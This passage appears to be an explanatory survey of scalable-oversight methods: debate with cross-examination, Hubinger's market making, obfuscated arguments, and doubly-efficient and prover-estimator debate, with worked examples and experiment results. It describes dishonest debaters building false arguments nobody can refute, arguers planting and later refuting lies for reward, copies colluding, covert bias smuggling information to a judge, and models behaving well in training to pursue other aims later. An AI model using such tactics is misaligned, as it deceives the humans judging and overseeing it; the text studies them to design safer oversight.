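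Barnes and Christiano later describe a version without the guess, which readers had objected to. The partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the questions from then on. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. This version still relies on the partner understanding those notes, whereas a copy of a model would start from the same state as the original.

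### Has anyone tested it?

The team's target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Their evidence consists of worked examples and their impression that cross-examination helped in practice.

In August 2020, Barnes asked for skilled deceivers to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). Screened judges would have five minutes for the final round. By the end of that year, Barnes and Christiano considered ambiguity one of the problems their rules had solved, but dishonest debaters had found arguments whose errors neither side could locate. This discovery, rather than a measured success rate, was the main result of the human experiments.

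Language models make cross-examination practical. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, a developer can run several copies of a model, or query the same model with the debate's previous messages removed from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as a process in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the current context, asks it whether a proposition is true or false, and uses the answer in the debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) would let debaters question earlier versions of their opponents and also inspect those versions' internal workings.

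Even so, no published experiment appears to have compared debates between language models with and without this rule. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included it in their debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges can question either GPT-4o debater, but the debater that answers has seen the whole exchange and can adjust what it claims to have meant. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has a stage called cross-examination, in which models attack each other's claims using a list of strategies, such as disputing the evidence or pressing the opponent on admitted uncertainties. This stage is closer to the objections in the 2019 rules.

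Two other experiments test questioning more directly, though neither has opponents arguing before a judge. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model asks another an average of six or seven questions about a factual claim and looks for contradictions. The method sometimes fails, apparently because the other model has a set of false beliefs that are consistent with each other. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) generates yes-or-no questions from a model's explanation of an answer and checks whether the model's replies match that explanation.

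The failures in *LM vs LM* show why consistency is not enough to establish that an answer is true. A debater whose false beliefs are consistent with each other will never contradict itself, however many copies of it answer. Cross-examination can defeat such a debater only if the opponent knows that one of those beliefs is false and can prove it to the judge. Cross-examination should therefore help most when the opponent knows the truth and the dishonest argument depends on shifting meanings, as it did in the physics debates.

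Correct verdicts would also not settle everything that matters about a debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which true things the judge hears and how to present them.

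## Can a market in predicted judgments replace the second debater?

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed aiming for what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that could matter, instead of only those that two debaters choose. One model, the predictor (Hubinger's "M"), predicts the judge's final belief. A second model, the arguer ("Adv"), looks for the argument that would change that prediction most.

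### How the prediction settles

For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and gives the probability that the judge will finally assign to "yes".
2. The arguer, which may put any question to the predictor, writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, up or down.
3. The models repeat these two steps until the prediction stops changing or they run out of rounds.
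4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, h.

Training makes each model's loss as small as it can. If pₜ is the prediction at step t, the predictor's loss at that step is

−[h ln pₜ + (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)],

which is smallest when pₜ = h. The arguer's loss is

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|,

so it does best by causing the largest possible change in the next prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a drug speeds up recovery, and the predictor has had little training. The judge ends at h = 0.80.

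| Prediction | Predictor's loss | Argument that follows | Next prediction | Arguer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | Patients who took the drug recovered sooner | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | Doctors gave it mainly to patients who were less ill (false) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | Hospital records show that both groups were equally ill | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | Nothing new | 0.80 | 0 |

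The false claim earned the arguer more than anything else it wrote and caused the predictor's largest loss. Further training should teach the predictor to expect both the claim and its refutation. The predictor can reach the lowest possible loss, 0.50, at every step only by predicting 0.80 from the start. Once it does, the false claim no longer changes its prediction, and the arguer earns nothing.

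The developer then deploys the predictor and discards the arguer, which is unlikely to be useful because its target keeps shifting as the predictor learns. Users get the predicted verdict without waiting for arguments.

A probability without reasons is of limited use, so Hubinger also describes a version in which the predictor gives a probability distribution over all the texts the judge might write as a final answer. In this version, the arguer is rewarded when the previous distribution predicts the next one poorly. The deployed predictor can write out answers, including explanations.

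### Why it resembles a market

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price of a share works as a probability. Hubinger imagines a trader who can change the probability itself. Say that "yes" shares cost $0.60 and the trader has $60. If the trader can raise the probability to 0.85, they should first buy 100 "yes" shares, which will then be worth $85 on average. If the trader can lower it to 0.35, they should first buy 150 "no" shares at $0.40 each, which will then be worth $97.50 on average. The profit grows with the size of the change. A trader with budget b who moves the probability from p to q gains b(q − p)/p on average if it rises and b(p − q)/(1 − p) if it falls.

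In market making, the event being traded is the judge's final "yes". The predictor sets the price, and traders act by making arguments. If the price holds steady while traders are free to argue, none of them has a profitable argument left. A stable prediction should therefore match what the judge would believe after hearing every available argument, even if most of them were never made. Debate shows the judge the best case for two positions, whereas the arguer in market making can raise any position that might persuade the judge.

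Hubinger concedes that a settled belief can still be false, because some wrong arguments may convince people more than any right one, even after they have heard all the counterarguments. One reader noted that the first argument might persuade the judge both of something and not to read the rest, though debate has the same weakness. Another asked how the predictor would handle a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training, such as whether liberal democracy is a good idea, put to an educated person in 1690. If training always stopped after ten rounds, the predictor might report whatever the judge would think after ten rounds. Hubinger intended training to stop only when the prediction settles, but considered how the predictor would behave on longer questions to be an empirical question that nobody could yet answer.

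### Why each model must care only about the current step

In the drug example, the lie and its refutation together earned the arguer 1.15, although they left the prediction slightly lower than before. An arguer that counted its gains over the whole exchange would have a reason to plant false claims and refute them later. It could also hold back evidence. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind, but Paul Christiano eventually judged the scheme untenable because the liar would release the information in tiny pieces. An arguer that counts only its gain from the current step should instead present at once everything that moves the prediction in its chosen direction.

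The predictor needs the same restriction, which Hubinger calls myopia. Its predictions can influence what happens next, so a predictor that looked ahead might choose predictions that make the judge's final view easier to guess.

Hubinger counts this requirement as an advantage. Debate already needs models that consider only the current debate, since a model that plans further ahead could behave well in training in order to pursue other aims after deployment. But debaters must plan within a debate, and it is hard to tell from a model's internal workings whether its planning stops when the debate ends. In market making, any planning across steps is a warning sign, which should be easier to detect. As a check, the predictor would estimate what the judge would conclude about each model after inspecting it, and both models' losses would include a penalty based on this estimate. Hubinger says nobody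 knows whether such checks would work.

Cross-examination is easy to add because the arguer can question the copy of itself that wrote an earlier argument and inspect that copy's internal workings. If the claim about less ill patients was a lie, a contradiction in the copy's answers would reveal it to the judge and swing the prediction back, earning the arguer a large reward. In the long run, lies that are always exposed should stop being rewarded. However, this restrains only the arguer, and the developer deploys the predictor.

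### What the judge loses without an opponent

Market making, like debate, exposes weak arguments to counterarguments, since an arguer that moves the prediction with a weak argument can earn more reward by refuting it. But unlike in debate, no model's reward depends on which answer wins. The arguer may argue for "yes" at one step and "no" at the next, and it keeps the reward for a claim even if that claim is later refuted.

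The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in a discussion of the proposal that replacing the second debater with a market removes most of the help that debate gives the judge. The predictor learns what the judge will conclude from the arguments shown, so the judge must be able to reach the right answer from those arguments alone. That limits the method to problems in NP, whereas debate can handle problems in PSPACE.

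Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and the list is again 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 4, 7, 6. In a debate, the judge can accept 17 as the sum of the first four numbers without adding them, because a critic who could show that 17 was wrong would have disputed it. In market making, no model loses by letting a false half-sum stand, so the judge has no reason to trust a half-sum it hasn't checked. The arguments must therefore show all seven additions. For the list of 1,048,576 numbers, they must show 1,048,575 additions, whereas debate needs twenty splits.

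### Citing the predictor's own answers

Hubinger replied that the arguer can quote the predictor. Suppose the judge listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor gives x for its first half and y for its second half, and x + y = z.

If the predictor is wrong about a single entry, an argument of the first kind corrects it, so training removes the error. For the pair 9 and 4, the arguer can then cite two correct entries, and any prediction except 13 can be corrected. The same is true of 7 and 6, which also add up to 13, then of the last four numbers, where 13 + 13 = 26, and finally of the whole list, where 17 + 26 = 43. The judge does one addition, however long the list is.

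In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extends this from sums to any computation. The judge accepts only arguments that carry out one step of a program and cite the predictor's answer for the rest of the run. When the program has one step left, the judge can check the outcome directly, so a perfectly trained predictor must be correct in that case. It must then also be correct with two steps left, then three, and so on. Such a predictor therefore gives correct answers to every problem in R, the class of decidable problems, which are those that some program can settle in a finite time.

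The proof relies on pointers, which are references to texts that may be too long for the judge to read. Without pointers, the method still reaches EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In that case, the judge asks about one symbol in the program's memory at one numbered step. The questions stay short because even the number 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits to write. EXP contains PSPACE, and R contains both EXP and NEXP, the class that debate with cross-examination reaches.

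The market itself may have little to do with why market making reaches EXP. Hubinger used the same construction in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* to show that amplification and recursive reward modeling also reach EXP, and neither rewards a model for upsetting predictions. Like market making, both let the judge rely on the model's answers to other questions.

Another reader suspected that debate would also reach R if the debaters reliably answered all smaller questions correctly. Hubinger replied that the proof derives this correctness step by step instead of assuming it. He added that an attempt at a similar proof for debate had failed because the judge can follow only arguments of polynomial length.

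### Support that goes in circles

The reply to Shah works only if the answers the judge relies on are correct, and early in training many are not. If the predictor wrongly gives 28 for the last four numbers, the arguer can cite that answer to change the correct total of 43 to 45. The judge then confirms 45, which trains the predictor on a false answer.

Training on small questions first reduces this danger, but errors can still accumulate. The list of 1,048,576 numbers involves about 2.1 million questions, counting every entry and every partial sum. If the predictor adds an independent error to one answer in a million, there is about an 88% chance that at least one answer will be wrong, and the error will usually carry through to the total. The judge does one addition per question, but the guarantee holds only if the predictor has learned the answers to all of these questions. For a related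 reason, one commenter thought R was probably the wrong result, because the proof doesn't account for how little human data a developer can collect. The commenter had no formal argument for this.

Shah's main worry was circular support. Suppose the predictor gives 45 for the whole list and 28 for the last four numbers. The arguer can defend the 45 because 17 + 28 = 45, and the 28 because 45 − 17 = 28. The judge can check the arithmetic, which is correct in both cases. But neither answer is ever checked against the numbers in the list, so the predictor can keep giving both false answers.

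The judge can prevent this by accepting only arguments that cite answers about shorter lists, which rules out the subtraction. The smaller questions are easy to identify for sums, but much less clear for a question like whether a company should buy its rival. The answer may depend on whether customers would stay, and that may depend in turn on whether the company is the kind that buys its rivals, so it's hard to say which question is smaller.

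Hubinger answered that, in theory, the judge can insist on ever smaller questions for any claim that a computer could settle. Shah objected that people could not do this in practice, any more than they could write down a reward that captures everything they want. Shah still thought it plausible that some other argument would break the circle in practice, because there are many routes to a true answer and the circle would hold only if they all failed in the same way. Both wanted to see experiments. Another participant suggested that judges would find a direct calculation more convincing than a roundabout one, particularly if they knew that a half-trained predictor is more reliable on simple questions. Correct answers would then spread from simple questions to harder ones, though the participant admitted that this is less natural outside computation.

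Debate has some protection against circular arguments because the judge sees the whole path of the argument, so an opponent can point out a circle short enough to fit within it. Barnes and Christiano's penalty for each choice of what to dispute also helps, since a circular argument never reaches a point that wins the debate. Amplification has the same weakness as market making. A person asked for 100 + 100 may ask an assistant for 2 × 100, and that assistant may ask another for 100 + 100.

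### An arguer that always gets paid

Shah also doubted that training would settle at all. In one example, 1,000 coins lie on a table and 600 show heads. The models see all the coins, but the judge sees only the ones the arguer reveals, one per argument, with at most ten arguments. The judge estimates the number of heads by counting those revealed so far and assuming that half of the other coins are heads.

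The judge's estimate starts at 500 heads. If the arguer reveals a coin at random each time, every coin moves that estimate by half a head. Because the next coin is unpredictable, the predictor's forecast moves by about the same amount, and the arguer earns a reward at every step. After ten coins, the judge's estimate is between 495 and 505. The predictor learns to forecast a number in that range, even though it has access to the correct answer, 600.

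If the predictor gave the truth immediately and never changed its prediction, the arguer would have nothing to gain. Shah therefore suspected that the arguer would stay unpredictable, for example by sometimes saying nothing, even if it had room to reveal every coin. More generally, training has no equilibrium if, for every answer, the arguer can say something that moves the judge away from it. In the example with eight numbers, the arguer might claim to have drawn two at random, 8 and 9, and conclude that the total is about 68. If this even slightly shifts a judge who usually follows the halving rule, the arguer has a reason to say it.

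One of Hubinger's answers was that the arguer can also cite the predictor's view of whether an argument should convince the judge. A misleading sample then loses its effect if another argument exposes it, and in the long run the arguer gains nothing by offering it. Shah accepted that this could work if the judge trusted the predictor and training did not break down, but those were the points in dispute. The judge in the coin game could also avoid the problem with a better strategy, such as counting by halves, but Shah saw no reason to expect judges to find such a strategy for every question.

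The second answer concerned myopia. Hubinger thought an arguer that stays unpredictable is looking beyond the current step, because it considers how its general habits shape the predictor. A properly myopic arguer would take the predictor as given and choose the best argument against it. Shah replied that if the predictor has adapted to an arguer that reveals coins at random, revealing them at random is rewarded at every step, so rewarding only the current step might not produce the kind of myopia Hubinger wants. Hubinger agreed that such rewards would not guarantee it and that training would need a further constraint.

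Debate has a firmer theoretical basis than market making. It is zero-sum, and Shah expected that one could prove that models trained against each other would converge on an equilibrium. Market making is not an ordinary two-player game, because the arguer is supposed to ignore the future even though each argument affects what it faces next. Shah suggested simulating the coin game to see whether the predictor ends up giving true answers.

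### What the language-model experiments tested

The first attempts to run the procedure with language models did not train them. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a project for a 2024 course, Holmes showed that open models can play both roles but did not measure whether the method worked.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, measured accuracy on a larger scale. One model makes a claim, gives its reasons and states a probability. A second copy of the same model then argues for the largest possible change, and the first revises its judgment. The two repeat this until the first has made ten judgments or its last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other. The baseline is the first judgment, before any argument.

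They ran this on 16 models and five sets of questions. The sets were TruthfulQA, everyday moral dilemmas from online forums (Scruples), general reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and the commonsense and justice parts of a test of moral judgment (ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
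|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(For GPT on the justice questions, Gho and colleagues give an average of −1.0, but their five individual results average −0.3.)

The Qwen models benefited most, particularly the middle sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model gained between 11 and 18 points on every test. In the other two families, accuracy fell in 20 of 45 cases, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did worse on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't use the arguments well, while the largest have less room to improve.

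A single first answer is also an easy baseline to beat, because the final judgment comes after several more rounds of work. Voting among independent answers would have been a fairer comparison, and it did well against extra critiques in experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. Gho and colleagues report that accuracy was up to 8% higher with market making than with debate, but that debate improved more over its own baseline in some configurations.

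Their market differs from Hubinger's in ways that matter for the dispute with Shah. It has no judge, so the first model estimates whether a claim is true, not what someone else will come to believe. It reports its answer after reading the arguments, whereas Hubinger's predictor learns to anticipate them. The second model's prompt tells it to move the probability, but it isn't rewarded for doing so and could not have learned to stay unpredictable. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 as settled even though the answer has changed from "no" to "yes". The experiments therefore test whether models improve their answers when a copy argues with them, and Gho and colleagues assume that both copies take part in good faith.

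### Paying for improvement instead of movement

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, generalize market making from forecasts to any decision a person has to make. They start from the problem that rewarding information for its immediate effect can encourage a model to leave out context. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, one fact raises this to 40%, and a second fact lowers it to 20%. A model with access to both facts earns more by revealing only the first.

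In their mechanism, copies of one model take turns to supply information. After each piece, the judge notes which option they would now choose. At the end, knowing everything the copies have supplied, the judge estimates how good each of these provisional choices was. The reward for a piece of information is

(value of the choice after it) − (value of the choice before it) − (its cost),

with both values estimated at the end.

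In the drug example, suppose that the judge's own estimate had moved as the prediction did, that this estimate is scored logarithmically, and that arguments carry no penalty. The reward for each argument is then the fall in the predictor's loss shown in the table. The first true argument earns 0.08, the false claim loses 0.66, and the refutation earns 0.67. The false claim earned the most under Hubinger's rule. Rewarding arguments this way instead removes the reward for a lie that is later exposed, although it still depends on some copy exposing the lie.

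Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also work out what fully rational copies would do. The first copy supplies the piece of information that looks most valuable to the judge among those that no later copy can profitably add to, and all the others stay silent. A piece of information qualifies if every profitable reply to it has a profitable counter-reply, and so on, which is close to the pattern of moves in debate. The number of copies must have no fixed limit because the game is not zero-sum, and a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward. Without a limit, a newcomer can always profit by exposing the group.

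The result does not guarantee the best decision. In a counterexample from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a person chooses between two options, and the right one is worth 1 more than the wrong one. A low-cost argument favours the right option, a low-cost rebuttal undermines that argument, and a reply that defeats the rebuttal costs 100. No copy will spend 100 to defend a gain of 1, so the first argument never appears and the person chooses the wrong option. The researchers hope to prove that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the correct information, but have not yet done so.

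## What goes wrong when neither side can find the flaw?

An obfuscated argument is false, but neither debater can tell which subclaim is wrong. The proposer can build one without knowing where the flaw is. Buhl and colleagues consider such arguments the main way debate could fail to reach the verdict that a full examination would give.

### A factor nobody can find

In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly tell that a large number is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, without finding any of those factors. For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, the remainder is 4, so 15 can't be prime. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a comparably fast way to find the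 factors.

Suppose the proposer claims that 985,961 is prime. It is actually 743 × 1,327, but assume that neither debater can discover this, as would be the case with a much larger number. A composite number always has a factor above 1 that is no larger than its square root, which here is about 993. The proposer therefore splits the numbers up to 1,000 into ten blocks of 100 and claims that no block contains such a factor. Only the claim about 701–800 is false. The critic disputes one block, and the proposer splits it into ten blocks of ten. The critic disputes one of those, and the proposer splits it into single numbers. The critic then disputes one number, and the judge can check that claim with one division. The critic wins only if it chooses 701–800, then 741–750, then 743, which a critic that guesses will do in one debate in a thousand.

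If exactly one of the q subclaims at each of d levels is false, a critic who guesses reaches the flaw with probability 1/qᵈ. RSA-2048, a number published as a factoring challenge, has 617 digits. Dividing the range of its possible factors into ten parts at each level takes about 309 levels, so guessing would succeed about once in 10³⁰⁹ debates.

The critic could instead defend the fast test. Barnes and Christiano imagine an honest debater who proves that the test works, and a dishonest one who replies that the proof must contain an error somewhere. Each debater now claims that the other's argument contains an error. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, those steps will almost certainly all be correct. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of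 a huge number. They worry more about false arguments that look just like honest ones.

### An error spread over both halves

In the eight-number debate, the critic could add up each half and see which one contained the surplus. Barnes and colleagues describe a proposer that splits its surplus so that neither half looks wrong. They call the general difficulty the long computation problem.

Suppose both debaters know that exactly 1,000 numbers in a long range have some property, but the proposer claims 1,008. They can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over longer ones. The proposer estimates 503 for the first half and 495 for the second, which makes 998, ten short of its claim. It adds five to each estimate and claims 508 and 500. The critic's own estimates are just as rough, so it has to choose at random which half to challenge.

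On average, each half contains a surplus of about 4, each quarter 2, and each eighth 1. After further splits, most ranges contain no error. Ten splits produce 1,024 short ranges with about eight errors among them, so the critic has roughly a 1 in 128 chance of ending at a false count.

### How it arose in debates between people

In one case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side cited Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, and argued that the pipes had different pressures and so squirted different distances. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but the team wanted verdicts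 to rest on one small claim.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Their method is to find a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argue that the subclaim is true and implies the answer.

A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is false, and the debater need not know which. Treating each assertion the same way gives four assertions, again with one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

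Honest arguments in these debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano mapped two that had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. It is therefore unclear how often models trained to debate would come up with such arguments.

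### Remedies that did not work

The team's existing rules did not help. Under cross-examination, a proposer can consistently answer that no block contains a factor.

The rules also let debaters state probabilities. An honest critic can correctly say that each of the 1,024 assertions has a 0.1% chance of being false. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have to distinguish assertions that are 99.9% likely to be true from assertions that are certain.

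Banning long arguments in which every step matters would also exclude many honest ones. The judge also can't insist that a debater give its real reasons, because an expert may rely on intuition and shortcuts that it has to replace with a longer argument for someone who doesn't share them.

One reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. But an honest debater may have only a feeling, based on many similar problems, that the argument's approach tends to get messy, and debate is poorly suited to defending knowledge that comes from patterns in experience.

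*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) proposes testing whether the proposer can know what it claims. The critic multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the product's factors. If the copy wrongly claims that a block contains no factor, the critic can win by revealing the factor.

This remedy fails if the copy admits that it doesn't know. The admission should count against the original argument only if the two problems are equally hard, and the researchers had no rigorous way to show that. The critic also can't always make a problem with a known answer. Some puzzles use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that it is very hard to recover. For some of these puzzles, it is hard to produce even one together with its solution.

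### Why critique and decomposition have the same problem

In a recursive critique, a critic can say that the argument about 985,961 must be wrong somewhere, but this gives the next critic no specific flaw to check. If the rules accept only flaws that a verifier can confirm, the argument passes. Adding more levels of critique does not help if every critic has to do the same search to find the flaw.

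Amplification fails when the model can't answer some of the person's subquestions. For example, a person checking whether a number is prime might split the possible factors into blocks and ask the model whether each block contains a factor. If the model misses a factor and answers no for every block, the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. As with debate, telling this apart from a sound decomposition may require expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

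Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have only polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA. For these problems, the proposer writes a proof of polynomial length, and a polynomial-time judge checks it, possibly using random choices. This is well short of the earlier hope of reaching PSPACE or NEXP. Searching at random for a flaw still works if the argument is small, or if it is so robust that a false conclusion would require many false subclaims.

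### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscated arguments by removing the repeated splitting. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out every step of its argument.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier material it depends on, then decides whether it is correct.

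The proposer now has to defend the claim that 985,961 is prime by writing out a division by every possible factor. The critic can repeat the divisions and point out that 743 is a factor. Nobody could write such a list for RSA-2048, so the proposer can't use this argument there. An honest proposer can still show that RSA-2048 is composite by writing out the fast test.

If the argument has T steps, an honest proposer needs time of order T log T to write it out. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and the critic can find such a step in about the same time by doing the computation itself. The judge needs at most one human judgment, regardless of T. Only the label identifying the step gets longer as T grows, and 20 bits are enough for a million steps.

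The honest side always wins, so completeness is 1 and the chance of accepting a false claim is 0. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, the honest side needed unlimited power as well.

The guarantee also covers problems where the proposer has to find a solution. The proposer first writes down the solution, such as a plan, and then argues that it works. In both cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only questions put to actual people. The debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say, and the theorem assumes the honest debater's predictions are accurate.

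A judge needs only one check when a critic can point to the flaw. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need equal ability, but it does need an honest side. Chen, Kalai and Xi propose using a single prover instead, which works if a small share of wrong judgments can't change the result. If a false result would require at least 1% of the judgments to be wrong, 300 random checks would find at least one wrong judgment about 95% of the time. But if one wrong judgment in a million can change the result, a judge without a critic may have to check them all.

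### When people disagree about a step

Many steps depend on judgments about which reasonable people differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle these with a version that uses cross-examination:

1. For each step, the proposer estimates the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. The debaters draw a random number together. Each asks a fresh copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The step counts as a yes if the result is no higher than the proposer's estimate.
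3. The critic accepts the estimate or stops the debate to dispute it.
4. If the critic disputes an estimate, the judge collects many human answers to that question. The proposer wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to its estimate. If the critic never objects, the last step gives the verdict.

The random number is fair as long as one side draws honestly, because neither copy can adjust its number to the other's.

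Suppose the proposer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks human raters about that study alone. The proposer wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

Small errors in the estimates can add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a number K, which limits how sensitive the result is to human answers. If the probability of every answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final result must shift by less than Kε. If an argument needs 1,000 separate yeses, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% reduces the chance of a final yes from 100% to 37%, so K has to be above 600.

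The number of human answers needed grows with K², so the method reduces human judging only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. The proof also uses very large constants, requiring 192d² ln 100 answers to one disputed question, where d is 150K rounded up. Even for K = 1, that is about 20 million answers, and the proposer's estimate must be within about 0.17 percentage points of the result. The theorem therefore describes how the number of answers grows, and a practical version would need far smaller constants.

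The guarantee is also weaker than in the simple version. The judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise the chance of a correct result to about 98%.

Holland and colleagues point out that a proposer can bias many estimates slightly without changing the verdict. Together, these biases can give the judge information about a hidden question the debate was not meant to address, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking several rounds together for a persistent bias, which takes the judge more work.

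### What it gives up

Doubly-efficient debate saves the judge from reading the whole argument, but the proposer still has to write it. For a large software change, the proposer would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. With recursion, the proposer explains only the parts the critic disputes.

The full argument may also be far longer than the model's own reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps using shortcuts it learned in training, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to check each one. To give the full argument, the proposer has to write out a million steps. In a recursive debate, it could write its own 1,000 steps and expand only the one the critic disputes, for a total of 2,000.

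But the critic has to know which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute. If the proposer has filled them with claims that neither side can check, such as where the factors of a huge number lie, the critic has to guess, and finding the flaw may again take all million steps.

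## How does prover-estimator debate deal with flaws that nobody can find?

In prover-estimator debate, the proposer expands only one branch of its argument, but the critic does not have to know which branch is false because it only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The proposer must then find a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the proposer can't do this reliably, and its false argument earns no reward on average.

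Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. They compare the estimator to someone reviewing a large software change, who may not be able to find a bug but can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests of those parts. If the code works, the programmer can supply enough tests to make the case, even if no single test is conclusive. If the code is tangled and hides bugs that nobody can find, the reviewer will assign low probabilities to the claim that its parts work, and the programmer can't show which of those probabilities are unreasonable.

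### The rules

The rules set in advance how many times the proposer splits a claim (d) and how the truth of a claim follows from the truth of its q subclaims, for example by majority vote. They also set a number ρ that limits how strongly small errors in the subclaims may affect the claim. Payments go from the critic to the proposer, or the other way if negative, and their sizes depend on r = 1/ρ.

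1. The proposer says whether the main claim is true or false, and the critic gives the probability that it is true. A random draw with that probability produces "true" or "false". If the draw matches the proposer's answer, the critic pays rᵈ⁺¹.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Three subclaims have eight combinations.
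4. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the agreed rule shows whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If the proposer said "too low", the critic pays rᵏ × (this result − its earlier probability). For "too high" the sign is reversed, and for "about right" the payment is zero. Here k is the number of splits left, counting this one.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Its probability is the total that the critic gave to the combinations in which it is true. The models repeat steps 2 to 5 until the proposer has made d splits.
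6. The proposer says in which direction the last probability is wrong, and the judge decides whether the last claim is true (1) or false (0). The critic pays the difference as in step 4, but at full weight.

If the last claim depends on evidence from the proposer, that evidence comes from a copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate, as in cross-examination.

Step 4 penalizes a critic that contradicts itself. Suppose the critic gives a claim a 20% probability, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 70%. A proposer that said "too low" earns rᵏ × 0.5 on average. The agreed rule settles this result, so the judge decides only the last claim.

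### A true claim that rests on three others

Suppose that a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and that all three are true. The proposer splits the claim once, so d = 1, and ρ = 1.5. The rewards at the opening, after the split and at the verdict then have weights of 0.444, 0.667 and 1. The proposer honestly answers "true" and always says that the critic's probability is too low.

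The table shows the average payments from three kinds of critic.

| Critic | Opening | After the split | Judge's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.444 × 1 = 0.444 | 0.667 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.444 |
| Opens at 20%, then turns honest | 0.444 × 0.2 = 0.089 | 0.667 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.533 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.622 |
| Opens at 20% and keeps its story | 0.444 × 0.2 = 0.089 | 0.667 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0 | 1 − 0.467 = 0.533 | 0.622 |

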